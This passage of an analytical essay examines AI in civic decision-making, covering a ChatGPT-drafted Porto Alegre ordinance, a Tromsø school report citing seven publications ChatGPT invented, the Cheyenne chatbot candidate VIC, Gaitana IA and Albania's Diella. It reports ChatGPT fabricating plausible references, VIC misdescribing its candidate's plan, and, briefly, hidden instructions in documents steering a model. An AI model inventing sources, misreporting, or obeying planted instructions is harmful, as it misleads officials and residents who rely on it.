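Wu and four other councillors asked the district to reconsider, and Wu pledged to vote against the schools' budget if the timetable went ahead. Chang announced the timetable's withdrawal and later resigned. The civil rights groups had named the administration, the committee and the mayor, but voters could remove only the mayor. Researchers have run experiments to test whether algorithms generally shift blame away from politicians, which one protest cannot establish.

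Wu is now mayor, and the committee is still appointed. On 2 December 2026 the city council voted 11 to 1 to advance a petition to change this (Miller, 2026, *Council approves home rule petition on school governance*). Hours earlier, Wu had told councillors that she would not support a move to an elected committee (Daniel, 2026, *Wu tells Council she’ll block bid for home rule*).

### Reversal before and after the start of term

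Chang withdrew the times by letter about nine months before they would have taken effect. Registration for the next school year did not open until 3 January, so families could still choose schools based on the old times. The district gave up the predicted savings and teenagers kept their early starts, but nobody had to reverse a schedule already in use.

Nobody appears to have estimated what it would have cost to reverse the changes a year later. Restoring the old times would have meant changing about 105 schools again, along with their bus routes, staff hours and after-school programmes. If the district had already spent the $12 million in classrooms, it would have had to cut that spending or find the money elsewhere. A family that had paid $700 a month for childcare over a ten-month school year would not have got its $7,000 back. Families who had come to rely on later high-school starts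 would also have had reason to protest.

Another American district, JCPS, discovered its problems after term began. In 2023 it used a company's AI-generated plan to cut its bus routes from 730 to 600, and people called the result a "transportation disaster". *AI bus route fail* (2023) blames the decision to cut so many routes more than it blames the AI.

### What became of the timetable and the routing tool

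Chang's letter promised a new schedule for later years, but opposition was still blocking the wider plan in March 2019. The routing tool lasted longer than the timetable. Route Fifty (2019) reported in August that the program routed the whole system at once and that staff then adjusted the result. The new routes had saved money without lengthening the average ride, whereas the timetable would have changed the daily schedule at most of the city's schools.

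Delarue and Martin tried a different approach in San Francisco, where the school district needed later start times to comply with a state law. With Zhen Lian of Yale, they built a simpler model that produced a timetable in tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston. Officials could tick constraints in a spreadsheet and see which good options remained, so they could see the consequences of their priorities before settling them.

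San Francisco adopted new school times for 2021-22 and saved nearly $5.5 million a year, according to UVA Darden. A survey a year later suggested that most elementary-school parents and staff approved. But San Francisco differed from Boston in more than its tool. It had a legal deadline, and its pupils were learning online when the district chose the new times, so the change coincided with their return to school.

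## AI-written papers before two city councils: Porto Alegre and Tromsø

In Porto Alegre and Tromsø, people read official papers without knowing that a language model had helped to write them, whereas everyone in the Boston dispute knew that a program had produced the timetable. Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil, passed an ordinance in 2023 that OpenAI's ChatGPT had drafted for one of the city's councillors. In 2025, Tromsø, in northern Norway, proposed closing schools and nurseries, and supported the plan with a report citing publications that ChatGPT had invented.

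### How ChatGPT drafted an ordinance

Porto Alegre has about 1.3 million people and an elected council of 36. Councillor Ramiro Rosário wanted to stop the city's water department, DMAE, from charging property owners for a new water meter when someone stole the old one. In June 2023 he gave ChatGPT a one-sentence, 49-word prompt, which Scottish Legal News' *Brazil* gives in English. He named the city, the department and the ban he wanted, and specified that the law should originate in the legislature, not the executive. He did not mention deadlines, water bills or exceptions.

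Within seconds the model returned eight articles and a statement of reasons. Rosário's office filed the text unchanged on 7 June, according to a record on the website of the city council, the Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre. The statement of reasons broke off mid-sentence because that version of ChatGPT limited the length of its answers. Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* reports that Rosário did not notice the break until the council's drafting section told him. On 21 June his office sent a complete version, which ChatGPT had also written.

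Most of the ordinance's detail came from the model.

| Provision | In the prompt? | ChatGPT's draft | The ordinance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge for replacing a stolen meter | Yes | Protects the property's owner | Protects the "user of the service" |
| Reporting the theft | No | The owner must report it immediately | The user must report it immediately |
| Deadline for a new meter | No | 30 days after the report | 30 days after the report |
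| Missed deadline | No | The owner pays no water bills for the period without a meter | The department cannot charge for periods without measurement |
| Negligence | No | The department may charge an owner whose proven negligence led to the theft | The department may charge only a user whose negligence it can prove |
| Further rules | No | The department may issue them | Deleted |

The drafting section described its work as revision, spelling correction and better legislative technique. It turned ChatGPT's free-standing law into a new article of a 1987 law on water and sewerage. Replacing "owner" with "user" changed the meaning, since a tenant who pays the water bill is a user but does not own the property. According to the council's record, the section left the statement of reasons alone. Yet Rosário's *Projeto de Lei Complementar* (2023), the bill as filed, ends with a promise to protect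 the rights of users, where ChatGPT had written "owners".

Jeantet and Savarese (2023), in *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer*, reported that Rosário presented the proposal without making a single change. That is true of his own part, but the council voted on the drafting section's version. Several committees then examined the bill, according to The Brasilians' *Porto Alegre Passes Law 100% Written by ChatGPT*. The final text, Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Redação Final* (2023), has the same wording as the bill, so the committees did not change its provisions.

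The council passed the ordinance unanimously in October, and it took effect on 23 November. Six days later Rosário announced on social media that ChatGPT had written it. He told Jeantet and Savarese that he had kept this secret partly to start a debate about the technology. He said that if he had revealed it earlier, "the proposal certainly wouldn't even have been taken to a vote".

The council's president, Hamilton Sossmeier, learned of ChatGPT's role from that post. He first called it a "dangerous precedent" and worried that more complex laws might follow, although he acknowledged that no law forbade the practice. Within a day or so he read more, concluded that AI drafting was going to be a trend, and changed his mind. That is a reason to expect more such bills, but whether Rosário should have told his colleagues about this one is a separate question.

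### What secrecy took from the members who voted

Rosário knew that an AI had written the bill, but the other 35 members did not. They did have the full text of the rule, whereas Boston's School Committee had voted before families could see a time for each school. An ordinance has the same effect whoever drafts it, and members could work out what this one would do by reading it.

Suppose that a household reports a stolen meter on the day of the theft and the department installs a new one 40 days later. The department has missed the 30-day deadline, so on a plain reading of the ordinance it cannot charge for any of the 40 days. If it had finished on day 30, it could have charged for the whole period, so ten days of delay would cost it 40 days of revenue. A councillor who thought this too harsh would not have needed to know anything about ChatGPT to propose that households pay for only the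 first 30 days.

Council members could not tell from the text how much work lay behind it. A member who sees a 30-day deadline in a colleague's bill may reasonably assume that the colleague asked the water department how long a replacement takes, but Rosário had not chosen the figure. He told reporters that he liked the model's idea of waiving the water bills and kept it "even though it wasn't mine". Members who knew this might have asked the department about the deadline or what the waiver would cost.

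They might also have read the statement of reasons more sceptically. It states that owners often have to pay for stolen meters, but doesn't give the number of thefts, the cost or the typical waiting time. ChatGPT had no access to the department's records, so its claim about what happened in Porto Alegre was at best a plausible guess. Rosário may have known from residents that the claim was true, in which case he could have said so and given examples.

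Rosário's best defence is that councillors have never written all their own bills. He pointed out that they often copy the wording of a similar law from another city, and that ChatGPT does much the same with laws already on the internet. Staff and lobbyists draft bills too, and members do not usually ask who wrote each clause.

Drafting with a language model is less like copying another city's law than it seems. If Rosário had copied the deadline, a colleague could have called that city and asked whether its water department met it. A clause from a language model may resemble a law that works well somewhere, but nobody can trace it to that law and ask. Lobbyists who draft laws have interests that members would want to know about, which is a reason to disclose more about human drafting rather than less about AI drafting.

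He also argued that rejecting a useful measure only because of its origin would have been unfair to residents. Some members might have rejected it for that poor reason, but they were entitled to do so and to defend their choice to their voters. Rosário said he withheld the information because he expected it to change what they did, so he cannot also maintain that it was irrelevant to them.

The case involved little deference to a machine, though it is famous as an example of machine-made law. ChatGPT's authorship could not have been the 35 members' reason for adopting the text. If they deferred to anyone, it was to Rosário, the drafting section or the committees. Rosário chose the aim himself and thought at least one of the additions was a good idea. He also put his name to the bill, so residents know whom to blame if it works badly, and the council can amend it like any other ordinance.

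### From a decision of principle to a list of closures

Tromsø's case began on 27 October 2021, when the municipal council, without using AI, adopted principles for all future decisions about the city's schools. PwC's *Evaluering av bruk av kunstig intelligens i Tromsø kommune* (2025), an evaluation the municipality commissioned after the scandal, sets out these principles.

Three principles were to take priority over the rest. The municipality had to give weight to the quality of teaching and to children's contact with others their age, make its plans economically sustainable, and carry out a systematic analysis before changing anything. More specific principles ranked below these, including a wish for fewer, larger schools. As a guide, primary schools were to have no more than 600 pupils, and lower secondary and combined schools no more than 900.

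In January 2024 the municipality's senior managers appointed a project group to prepare a proposal covering both schools and nurseries. They wanted it by early September and expected savings from the 2026 budget. The group missed that deadline because the municipality wanted more time for consultation. It held public meetings in September, met nursery teachers in October and, in January 2025, consulted representatives of the interests of the Sámi, the region's indigenous people.

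On 18 February 2025 the unelected chief executive, who heads the administration, published a proposed structure and a supporting report, and invited comments. Residents discussed the plan at meetings between 10 and 20 March. Staff at the University of Tromsø, preparing a response for its teacher-training programme, then checked the report's references and found that some did not seem to exist. They told the press, and the administration learned of the problem on 27 March. It admitted the errors and the use of AI, stopped the consultation and withdrew the proposal.

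*Incident 1009* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, credits residents with the discovery. PwC's account is probably more reliable because it is more specific about who checked the references and why. Either way, the council had not yet voted on any closure.

### How the invented sources got into the report

PwC lists seven false references, all from a section on research and experience elsewhere. They include a 2019 study of centralisation and the use of resources, supposedly from the University of Stavanger, and a 2018 book on quality in schools attributed to Thomas Nordahl, a real professor of education. Nordahl said people had misinterpreted his work before but had never cited him for something he had not written.

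Someone in the project had prepared a text about school sizes. Staff asked ChatGPT to summarise it, and only then asked for sources. ChatGPT's list included publications that did not exist. Each had a plausible author, title, year and publisher, so a reader could discover the error only by looking up the publication.

Before publication, at least one person suspected a problem and asked, in a comment in the working draft, whether AI had generated the sources. The three people who led the writing told PwC that they had started checking the reference list but had not finished. Nobody had final responsibility for the report's accuracy. Each of the three checked their own text and seldom read the others'.

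Senior managers had little chance to catch the false references. Most received the documents on Friday 14 February, and the project presented them to the heads of schools and nurseries on Monday. The authors had also lost two days when managers moved the date forward so that the municipality's executive committee could see the plan. PwC doubts that managers would have found the false references in a general reading, even with more time.

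The education department had a written procedure for papers going to politicians that included a review by a manager. Some of the authors had never heard of it, because the project drew people from several departments. The project team also failed to open a file in the municipality's archive at the start, so its early documents were not archived. This makes it harder for an outsider to trace how a claim reached the final report.

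The group had listed 21 risks and scored each by multiplying its likelihood by its consequences, both rated from one to five. Local resistance scored 15 out of 25. AI was not on the list, even though the notes of one meeting included a reminder to members to be careful when using it. Colleagues in the project had encouraged its use to reduce the writing workload, and the staff mostly used ChatGPT through private accounts.

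The chief executive, Stig Tore Johnsen, publicly accepted responsibility, and the AI Incident Database notes that nothing indicates he used the model himself. PwC examined organisational failures and deliberately did not assess individuals. This suited an evaluation meant to improve procedures, but it left Thompson's problem of many hands unresolved, because the 47-page report does not identify who ignored the comment in the draft.

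### Whether the false sources changed the proposal

PwC concluded that the invented references had no effect on the proposal. It reasoned that they supported a section on school size and quality, and that the council had already decided in 2021 to have fewer, larger schools. This conclusion is convenient for the municipality and appears prominently in the evaluation's summary, but the detailed chapters contain reasons to doubt it.

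A few lines before stating this conclusion, PwC writes that it is unclear what was decisive for the proposed school structure. The project had spent much of its time on a matrix for comparing schools, then abandoned it after finding the factors hard to quantify, but the published report still described it. A separate document listed ten other criteria, including capacity, traffic and the best interests of the child. PwC could not tell why the project had chosen them or how they related to the 2021 principles. Because PwC did not know what had decided the proposal, it was poorly placed to rule out one of the possible influences.

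PwC also gives the wish for larger schools more authority than the council did. The council ranked that wish below the quality of teaching. Merging schools of 150 and 250 pupils into one of 400, for example, would satisfy the preference for fewer and larger schools and stay well under the limit of 600. But if good evidence showed that the children would learn less in the merged school, the council's ranking would count against the merger. The false references were in the section on the relationship between school size and quality, so they bore on a question that the 2021 decision had left open.

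A general preference for fewer schools also cannot identify which ones to close. There are 120 ways to choose three schools out of ten, and all of them fit that preference. A parent whose child's school is on the list wants to know why it was chosen over another. The 2021 decision set only the direction of the plan, but PwC seems to have treated it as if it had settled the whole plan.

The order in which staff used ChatGPT supports PwC's conclusion better than PwC's own argument does. The text on school sizes existed before anyone asked for sources, so the sources can hardly have persuaded the people who wrote it. But if the writers had based the text on real research, they could have cited that research, and if they had not, the section lacked the scientific basis it was said to have. It is also hard to see how true studies could have changed the proposal if false ones could not.

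The references could still have influenced people outside the project. Residents were reading the report to comment on it, and councillors would later have voted on a paper based on it. Seven studies might have reassured a councillor who was undecided about larger schools. PwC asked about the proposal "as presented", and its answer does not cover how the report would have affected a vote.

PwC accepted that the errors could damage trust in the municipality. Elected members depend on that trust, because most Norwegian councillors have other jobs and must rely on staff to verify the references in a long report. Once they know that nobody checked one section, they have reason to question the enrolment forecasts and building surveys too, even if those are correct. A councillor who distrusted the whole proposal after March 2025 would have had grounds to, because the bad footnotes were evidence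 of how carefully the administration had worked.

PwC recommended that any new proposal show how its authors had weighed the 2021 principles, and that someone actually review both the text and the references of papers that go to consultation or to politicians. Both recommendations are sensible, and the municipality could have followed them without any knowledge of AI.

### The search for new evidence

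In April 2026, more than a year after the withdrawal, Tromsø municipality advertised a contract for a new study, with bids due by 1 June. The notice, Tromsø kommune's *Knowledge basis nursery and school structure Tromsø municipality* (2026), calls for a "comprehensive, knowledge-based and verifiable basis" for later administrative and political decisions. It requires bidders to document their tax payments and environmental management. It sets no conditions on the use of AI or the checking of sources, though the full contract documents may.

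The pressure to save money has increased. In August 2026 the state placed Tromsø on a register of municipalities in financial difficulty (Hansen and Wingstad, *Nå er Tromsø på Robek*, 2026), and its regional governor must now approve the council's budget and borrowing. Managers had expected the school reform to produce savings that same year. This makes it harder for the council to postpone the question and gives it more reason to want an answer that residents will believe.

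Paying consultants does not guarantee one. In *Beklager feil i skolerapporter*, published on 1 December 2026, Holmquist (2026) reported that KS Konsulent, a consultancy that analyses school structures for Norwegian municipalities, had admitted that passages from earlier reports remained in its analyses of other municipalities. The firm rejected the label "copy consultants", promised better quality control and stood by its recommendations. The article does not mention Tromsø, but the firm's position is much like PwC's, that a faulty document can contain a sound conclusion. That may be true, but a council that has paid for an analysis of its own schools cannot tell from the document whether the conclusion is sound.

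### Disclosure and verification

Tromsø's error was more serious than Porto Alegre's. Porto Alegre's members did not know who had written a rule, but they could decide whether they liked it by reading it. A proposed 30-day deadline is neither true nor false, and it becomes law if the council votes for it. Tromsø's residents, however, received false evidence for a recommendation. A reference to a 2018 book is a claim about the world outside the report, so residents could not verify it just by reading the report, and someone who read the section on research carefully would have ended up worse informed than someone who skipped it.

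The two cases therefore call for different remedies. In Porto Alegre, members did not know that ChatGPT had drafted the bill and had itself proposed the deadline, the waiver and the exception for negligence, and one sentence on the first page would have informed them. In Tromsø, a similar notice would have put readers on their guard, but someone would still have had to look up the titles to find out which references were false. Seven searches in a library catalogue would probably have taken less than an hour.

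Verification also matters in Porto Alegre, because the statement of reasons contained factual claims about meter thefts. Disclosure would also have helped in Tromsø by showing reviewers which section to check first. But a council that had to choose one duty for papers that support a decision should choose verification, because it also catches false claims from human authors, including text consultants carried over from another town.

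AI use was also easier to discover in Tromsø, because the university's staff could look up the paper's references and the consultation gave them a reason to do so. Nothing in Porto Alegre's ordinance would have revealed that AI wrote it, and the public found out only because Rosário wanted it to. Anyone can check a reference, so doing that relies far less on the writer's honesty than a disclosure rule does.

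### Whether the rules reach elected members

Tromsø already had an AI policy when it published the report. It adopted the policy on 2 September 2024 and updated it several times over the following months. Under the policy, employees could use AI only for work and only with tools a manager had approved. They had to keep personal and confidential information out of it and never assume that AI text was correct. The municipality announced the policy on the staff intranet with a link but gave no training.

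The policy required employees to label AI-generated text that no human had assessed or checked, but it also required them to check all AI text. Read literally, it required a label only when an employee had already broken the checking rule. Under the policy, readers should also easily be able to tell when AI had generated something, which suggests a broader duty to label, but a busy author could have read the policy either way.

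PwC states in its summary that the report lacked the label the policy required, but qualifies this in the chapter on AI. There, PwC notes that the municipality adopted the policy in the middle of the project, so it may not have been in force when staff used ChatGPT. PwC still thinks staff should have labelled the text, and recommends a simpler rule requiring a label on all AI-generated content.

Neither version is addressed to councillors. The policy's stated purpose was to help the municipality's employees use AI safely and ethically, and PwC's proposals for training and approved tools also concern employees. Norway's Local Government Act requires the chief executive to make sure that matters put before elected bodies have been properly investigated. PwC considered that this duty did not yet apply directly in February 2025, because the proposal was still out for consultation, but it would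 have applied to the paper the council voted on. The duty binds the chief executive, and a Tromsø councillor who asked ChatGPT to write a motion, as Rosário did, would have broken neither it nor the policy.

There are reasons to treat staff and councillors differently. Managers can set and enforce rules for staff, but councillors answer to voters, and an administration that could discipline them for how they write their motions would have power over the people who are supposed to supervise it. This difference still matters, because a councillor's bill can become law with less preparation than a staff paper receives. In Porto Alegre, the drafting section reviewed the form of the text, and nobody was assigned to ask where the deadline came from.

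Some wider rules apply regardless of employment. The European Union's AI Act, which Norway planned to adopt, requires people and public bodies that use AI professionally to disclose when AI generated a text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty does not apply if a human has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. A councillor in Rosário's position could plausibly claim this exception, having read the bill and put his name to it. It is also debatable whether a bill is a text published to inform the public. Tromsø's administration would have had more difficulty claiming the exception, because a review that missed seven invented publications would not have checked that section adequately.

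The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, published guidelines for AI in parliaments in December 2024. They recommend training for members as well as staff, and their principles include transparency, accountability and human oversight. They come closer than Tromsø's policy to treating elected members as users of AI. But they are advice to parliaments as institutions. They would bind members only if a parliament wrote them into its own rules, and they have no force in a city council.

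A council can bind its members through its standing orders, the rules it adopts for its own meetings. Barry Finegold, a Massachusetts state senator who used ChatGPT to help write a bill on regulating AI, supports its use in drafting "as long as it's clear". He wanted a watermark on AI-generated work. A watermark in the wording could easily be lost in a legislature, because a drafting office may rewrite every article, as Porto Alegre's did. Colleagues would soon learn little from a bare statement that a member used AI if most members use it to tidy their prose.

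A more useful standing order would require a member who files a bill to identify any provision that came from an AI system and went beyond what the member had asked for, and to name a source for each factual claim in the statement of reasons. Rosário would have had to list the deadline, the waiver and the negligence exception, and to find some evidence of how often the department charged people for stolen meters. The council could refuse to schedule a bill until its sponsor had provided this information. It would be wise to require sources for every bill, so that a member gains nothing by hiding the use of AI.

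## Offering AI as the decision-maker: Cheyenne, Colombia and Albania

Ramiro Rosário hid ChatGPT's part in his ordinance until the council had passed it. Other politicians have advertised their AI systems from the start. In 2024, a candidate for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promised to carry out whatever a chatbot decided. In 2026, two candidates for Colombia's Congress offered to vote according to their supporters' wishes, as counted by a program. Albania's prime minister gave an AI system the title of minister in 2025.

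### A candidate who promised to obey a chatbot

Victor Miller worked at the public library in Cheyenne, a city of about 65,000 people. He used OpenAI's technology to build a chatbot called VIC (Virtual Integrated Citizen). Wolfson (2024), in *Meet VIC, Wyoming’s First AI Candidate Running For Cheyenne Mayor*, reported that Miller pledged to let VIC do "100% of the voting" and described himself as its "meat avatar". For each decision, he planned to give VIC the supporting documents, often hundreds of pages, along with discussions from meetings and residents' emails, and then carry out what it decided. A camera pointed at his laptop would show that he had followed VIC's decisions.

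Miller's campaign grew out of a dispute about public records. The city had told him he could not request them anonymously, although the state ombudsman agreed with him that no Wyoming law prevented it. He thought a program given all the laws would treat residents better. He also instructed VIC to have a sense of humour, to be sceptical of lofty proposals and never to change its votes.

VIC's description of the plan did not match Miller's. When Wolfson asked about the lack of a human touch, VIC described a partnership with a team of human collaborators. Miller denied this and said VIC would make every decision, and that he would have no more influence than any other resident. A voter who relied on VIC's answer would have misunderstood Miller's central promise.

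The city's list of candidates at first showed the name VIC. Wyoming's secretary of state, Chuck Gray, objected that a candidate must be a "qualified elector", which means a real person. His office does not certify candidates for city elections, so he put his view to the local clerk. In July the county clerk, Debra Lee, announced that VIC was not a registered voter, could not run for office and did not appear on the official ballot. Miller was a registered voter, so he could stand, and the rule did not stop him from promising to follow a program's decisions.

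Miller came fourth of six candidates in the primary on 20 August, according to GZERO Media's *The AI who lost an election*, and only the top two went on to the November election. He received 327 of 11,036 votes, or about 3%, while the sitting mayor, Patrick Collins, received 6,286. The result is weak evidence about what people think of AI in government because Miller was also an unknown candidate running against an incumbent. Survey experiments measure these opinions more directly.

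### What happens when the supplier withdraws the system

OpenAI shut down VIC in June, two months before the vote. According to Thier (2024), in *The rise and fall of America's AI mayoral candidate*, the company said Miller had broken its rules against using ChatGPT for political campaigning. He had said he would switch to Llama 3, a Meta model that anyone can download, but instead he quickly built "VIC 2.0" on the same OpenAI service, and it worked just as before. The ban had little effect, but only because OpenAI did not enforce it a second time.

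A mayor in Miller's position would have had a harder problem. If the supplier ended access just before the council voted on a large contract, the mayor could decide personally, which would break the pledge, or abstain, which would leave residents without the vote they elected someone to cast. He could also switch to another company's model. That would keep the name VIC in office, but the new model might produce a different decision on the contract, and nobody would have voted for that model.

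The supplier can also change the system without withdrawing it. AI companies regularly replace their models, and few models stay on sale for as long as a mayor's four-year term. A resident who questioned VIC in June 2024 and liked its answers could not have known how a successor would answer in 2027. A new model could change the city's decisions even if the company intended no political effect. If the company did have a stake in those decisions, perhaps because the council was considering a tax on data centres, residents could not have voted it out.

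A downloaded model such as Llama 3 would solve part of this problem. The city could keep the same version for the whole term, and no company could switch it off. But whoever ran the computer could alter the instructions, so control would move from the supplier to the mayor's office. Miller's camera would not have been an adequate safeguard, because it might show him copying out an answer but not which documents he had left out or how many times he had asked.

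Officials have always depended on other people's work, and an experienced finance director can resign the day before a budget vote. The mayor can still make the decision without the director, though perhaps less well. But if a mayor has promised to leave decisions to an AI and it becomes unavailable, the mayor has no legitimate fallback unless the pledge provides one.

### Gaitana IA and the votes of its members

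The AI program Gaitana IA, named after an Indigenous woman who became a symbol of resistance, appeared on Colombian ballot papers on 8 March 2026. Voters supported it by marking "IA", the Spanish abbreviation for artificial intelligence. Colombian law does not let a program stand for Congress, so the legal candidates were two people. *'Gaitana IA'* (Acosta, 2026) identifies them as Carlos Redondo Rincón, a Zenú engineer who ran for an Indigenous seat in the Senate, and Luz Rincón, an Embera-Katío sociologist who ran for the House of Representatives.

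Ynetnews' *AI enters politics* explains how the program would have chosen a position on a 200-page bill. The program would have turned the bill into five infographics, sent them to its community of more than 10,000 people, and sorted their views into "yes" and "no". The elected humans would then have voted in Congress with whichever side had more than 50%.

Gaitana's co-founder, Natalia Aase, gave Acosta a looser account. She called the system a tool for reaching consensus, based on the way Zenú men, women and young people meet around tables to discuss subjects like fishing or women's health. Members could propose topics and respond to bills, and at least 100 people had to approve a decision. The humans in Congress would then "decide the direction of the proposed laws", which suggests they would have kept some discretion. Aase also stressed that Gaitana was not a generative AI like ChatGPT,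 because it organised what its users told it.

Opinions are hard to convert into votes. A member might support a fishing bill only if it exempts small boats, and the program would have to record that answer as a yes or a no. Suppose 600 members reply, 290 in favour and 310 against. If the program misreads 11 opponents as supporters, the count becomes 301 to 299 and the vote in Congress changes. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Gaitana, a Blue AI Bot, Enters Colombia’s Parliamentary Race* describes members as giving "yes" and "no" verdicts themselves, which would avoid this error but give them no way to express a condition.

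The summaries could introduce bias earlier in the process. Five infographics cannot contain everything in 200 pages, and members who never learn that a bill bans certain nets cannot object to the ban. The person or program that designs the summaries therefore has some influence over the result, even if the count is perfect.

People without a reliable internet connection, or without time to study infographics, would have less say than members who replied to everything. In the example above, 301 replies would decide the position of a community of 10,000. Acosta reports that Colombian citizens could join through a link, so it is unclear how closely the members would have matched the Indigenous voters the seats were meant to represent.

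Redondo acknowledged that data security and the way different opinions were combined needed improvement. The system ran on three small servers. Aase said that it used a blockchain, a shared record designed to make later changes easy to detect, and argued that nobody could manipulate a hundred people without knowing who they were. But this anonymity also makes it difficult to check that a hundred accounts belong to a hundred people.

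Gaitana did not win a seat. It received fewer than 3,000 votes, less than 2% of the total for the Indigenous seat. Its online community had far more members than that, though some of the project's participants were too young to vote.

Miller and Redondo both campaigned against ordinary politicians, but they promised voters different things.

| | VIC | Gaitana IA |
|---|---|---|
| The program's task | To study the documents and reach a decision | To summarise bills, collect members' views and count them |
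| What the vote would reflect | The model's output, which depends on its training, Miller's instructions and the documents he supplied | The majority view of the members who replied |
| The human's task | To enter the documents and carry out the decision | To vote as the count required, perhaps with some discretion |
| How to detect a mistake | By arguing that the decision was wrong | By comparing the count with the replies, and the summary with the bill |

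Gaitana's task is closer to that of the program used in Polish civic budgets, which turns residents' votes into a list of projects. Gaitana's members could in principle prove that it had misreported their votes. A Cheyenne resident who disliked one of VIC's decisions could not have proved a similar error, because there would have been no earlier votes to check the decision against.

### Albania's AI "minister"

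Albania's Diella was part of the executive and did not sit or vote in parliament. Its announced task was to work on public procurement, the government's purchasing of goods, services and construction. The National Agency for Information Society had created it as a chatbot for the government's online services, using technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026).

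In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella as a member of his new cabinet. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reported that Diella would oversee all public procurement contracts and that Rama promised tenders completely free of corruption, because nobody could bribe or intimidate a program.

The formal documents did not name Diella as a minister. On 12 September President Bajram Begaj signed the decree appointing Rama. Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government* quotes its second article, which makes the prime minister responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence "Diella". The decree appointing the other ministers three days later did not include Diella, and the Albanian Government's own cabinet list mentions it only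 as one of Rama's responsibilities. The prime minister therefore has to answer for any mistake Diella makes.

Parliament had little opportunity to examine the arrangement. On 18 September, Rama used part of his speaking time to play a three-minute address by Diella's avatar, a woman in traditional dress. Opposition members banged on their desks. *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) reports that the speaker cut short the debate on the government's programme and the session ended after 25 minutes. The opposition boycotted the vote, and the programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament. Opposition members believed that Diella would help the government hide corruption, but they did not explain how.

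Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that the avatar had served as a distraction because the opposition debated Diella when it could have been debating the government's programme or legitimacy. *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (DW, October 2025), which quoted him, also reported that the government had published nothing about Diella's training data, code or human supervision, and that there was no evidence Diella had a real decision-making role.

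### The challenge in Albania's Constitutional Court

Thirty-nine members of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to annul the parts of the two decrees that concerned Diella. They argued that the president had no basis in the constitution or the law for creating a new kind of ministry or for giving the prime minister a responsibility. The court rejected their request by a majority on 8 October 2026.

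Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reproduces the court's statement, which sets out the principle that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, or alter who is responsible for them. But the judges found that none of the three procedures they considered allowed them to review the decrees. They can review general rules, but this provision affected only the prime minister. They can settle disputes over powers between state bodies, but the 39 members were neither a party to such a dispute nor directly harmed by it. They can also decide whether someone is eligible for a constitutional office, but they found no actual office-holder to assess.

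The full decision followed on 9 November. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court described Diella as a tool for processing data in procurement. It is neither a minister, because it has no legal capacity, nor a ministry, because it has no organisation, assets or legal responsibility of its own. Two judges dissented and would have annulled the provisions as unconstitutional.

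The opposition lost partly because Diella's role has so little legal effect. The government can keep calling it a minister, but the ruling gives it no authority to award a contract. If officials come to rely on its assessment of bids, a company that loses a tender will have a more concrete complaint than the 39 members had. The company could check the award against the published criteria and procurement law, much as people who received Robodebt demands could check them against the benefit rules.

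### From deciding tenders to supporting them

More than a year after the announcement, the procurement system that Diella was supposed to work in did not exist. In a speech published by the Media and Information Agency in autumn 2026 (*Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*), Rama said the government was ready to start building it. Diella would assemble a file on each business from more than 40 public registers, so bidders would no longer have to collect documents themselves. It would also help with technical specifications, spending limits and the evaluation of offers. According to the agency's summary, humans would still make the decisions.

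This plan is more sensible than the original, but it abandons the reason for calling Diella a minister. If officials make the decisions, people can still try to bribe them.

In February, bne IntelliNews' *Albanian actor says government used her likeness for 'AI minister'* (2026) reported that the actor Anila Bisha had taken the government to court, alleging that it had used her face and voice for Diella without permission. By September, investigators were looking into an alleged bid-rigging scheme at the agency that developed Diella, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The bid-rigging allegations concern the people who built a system promoted mainly as incorruptible, but they do not show that anyone tampered with Diella.

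### The case for handing over a representative's judgement

Miller's best argument was that councillors get the gist of an issue and then vote under the influence of whoever talks to them. A councillor who receives 600 pages before a meeting would need 20 hours to read them at two minutes a page, and many councillors have other jobs. A language model can process the same papers in minutes, an advantage that has grown since 2024 as models have improved. But councillors can use a model this way and still decide how to vote themselves. They can ask it to summarise the papers, point out contradictions and identify the pages that a person most needs to read.

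A program might also be more consistent than a mayor, who may treat applications from shopkeepers she knows more generously. Fixed formulas are reliably consistent, but language models are less so, since their answers can change with the wording of a request. Miller's instruction that VIC should never change its votes would have produced a less useful consistency, because it would also have preserved VIC's mistakes.

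Resistance to lobbying is the most direct argument for letting AI make the decision itself, because a dishonest mayor can ignore impartial advice. VIC had no donors, friends or career to protect. But lobbyists would have adapted. Miller planned to store residents' emails for use in later decisions, so a developer could have sent hundreds of messages in the names of invented residents. A document can also contain hidden instructions that a language model may follow. A human mayor can fall for a letter-writing campaign too, but can at least ask some of the writers to come to a meeting.

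Corruption can also occur before the program evaluates any bids. If an official writes a tender so that only one company qualifies, even an honest evaluator will choose that company. Automating the evaluation removes one opportunity for bribery but makes the others, such as the writing of the tender, more valuable.

The democratic argument rests on consent. Miller told voters what he intended to do, and a majority was free to elect him. Voters can already choose a candidate who always follows the party leadership, and many do. It seems inconsistent to let them choose that candidate but not one who always follows a chatbot, particularly if they have tried the chatbot themselves and prefer its answers.

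### Giving reasons and changing one's mind

The opposing side starts from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), a standard work of political theory. Pitkin argued that representing people means acting in their interest and responding to them. Representatives have to use their own judgement, but the people they represent can also judge for themselves, so the two will sometimes disagree. Representatives who go against their voters' wishes owe them a good explanation.

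By this standard, a mayor who only carries out VIC's decisions does not represent anyone very well. Suppose VIC decides to close a swimming pool and a resident asks why. Miller could read out the chatbot's reasons, but he could not say they had persuaded him, because he had promised not to let his own opinion count. If the resident then showed that the repair estimate was ten times too high, a conscientious mayor would reconsider. VIC could produce a new answer from the corrected figure, but it was instructed not to change its votes.

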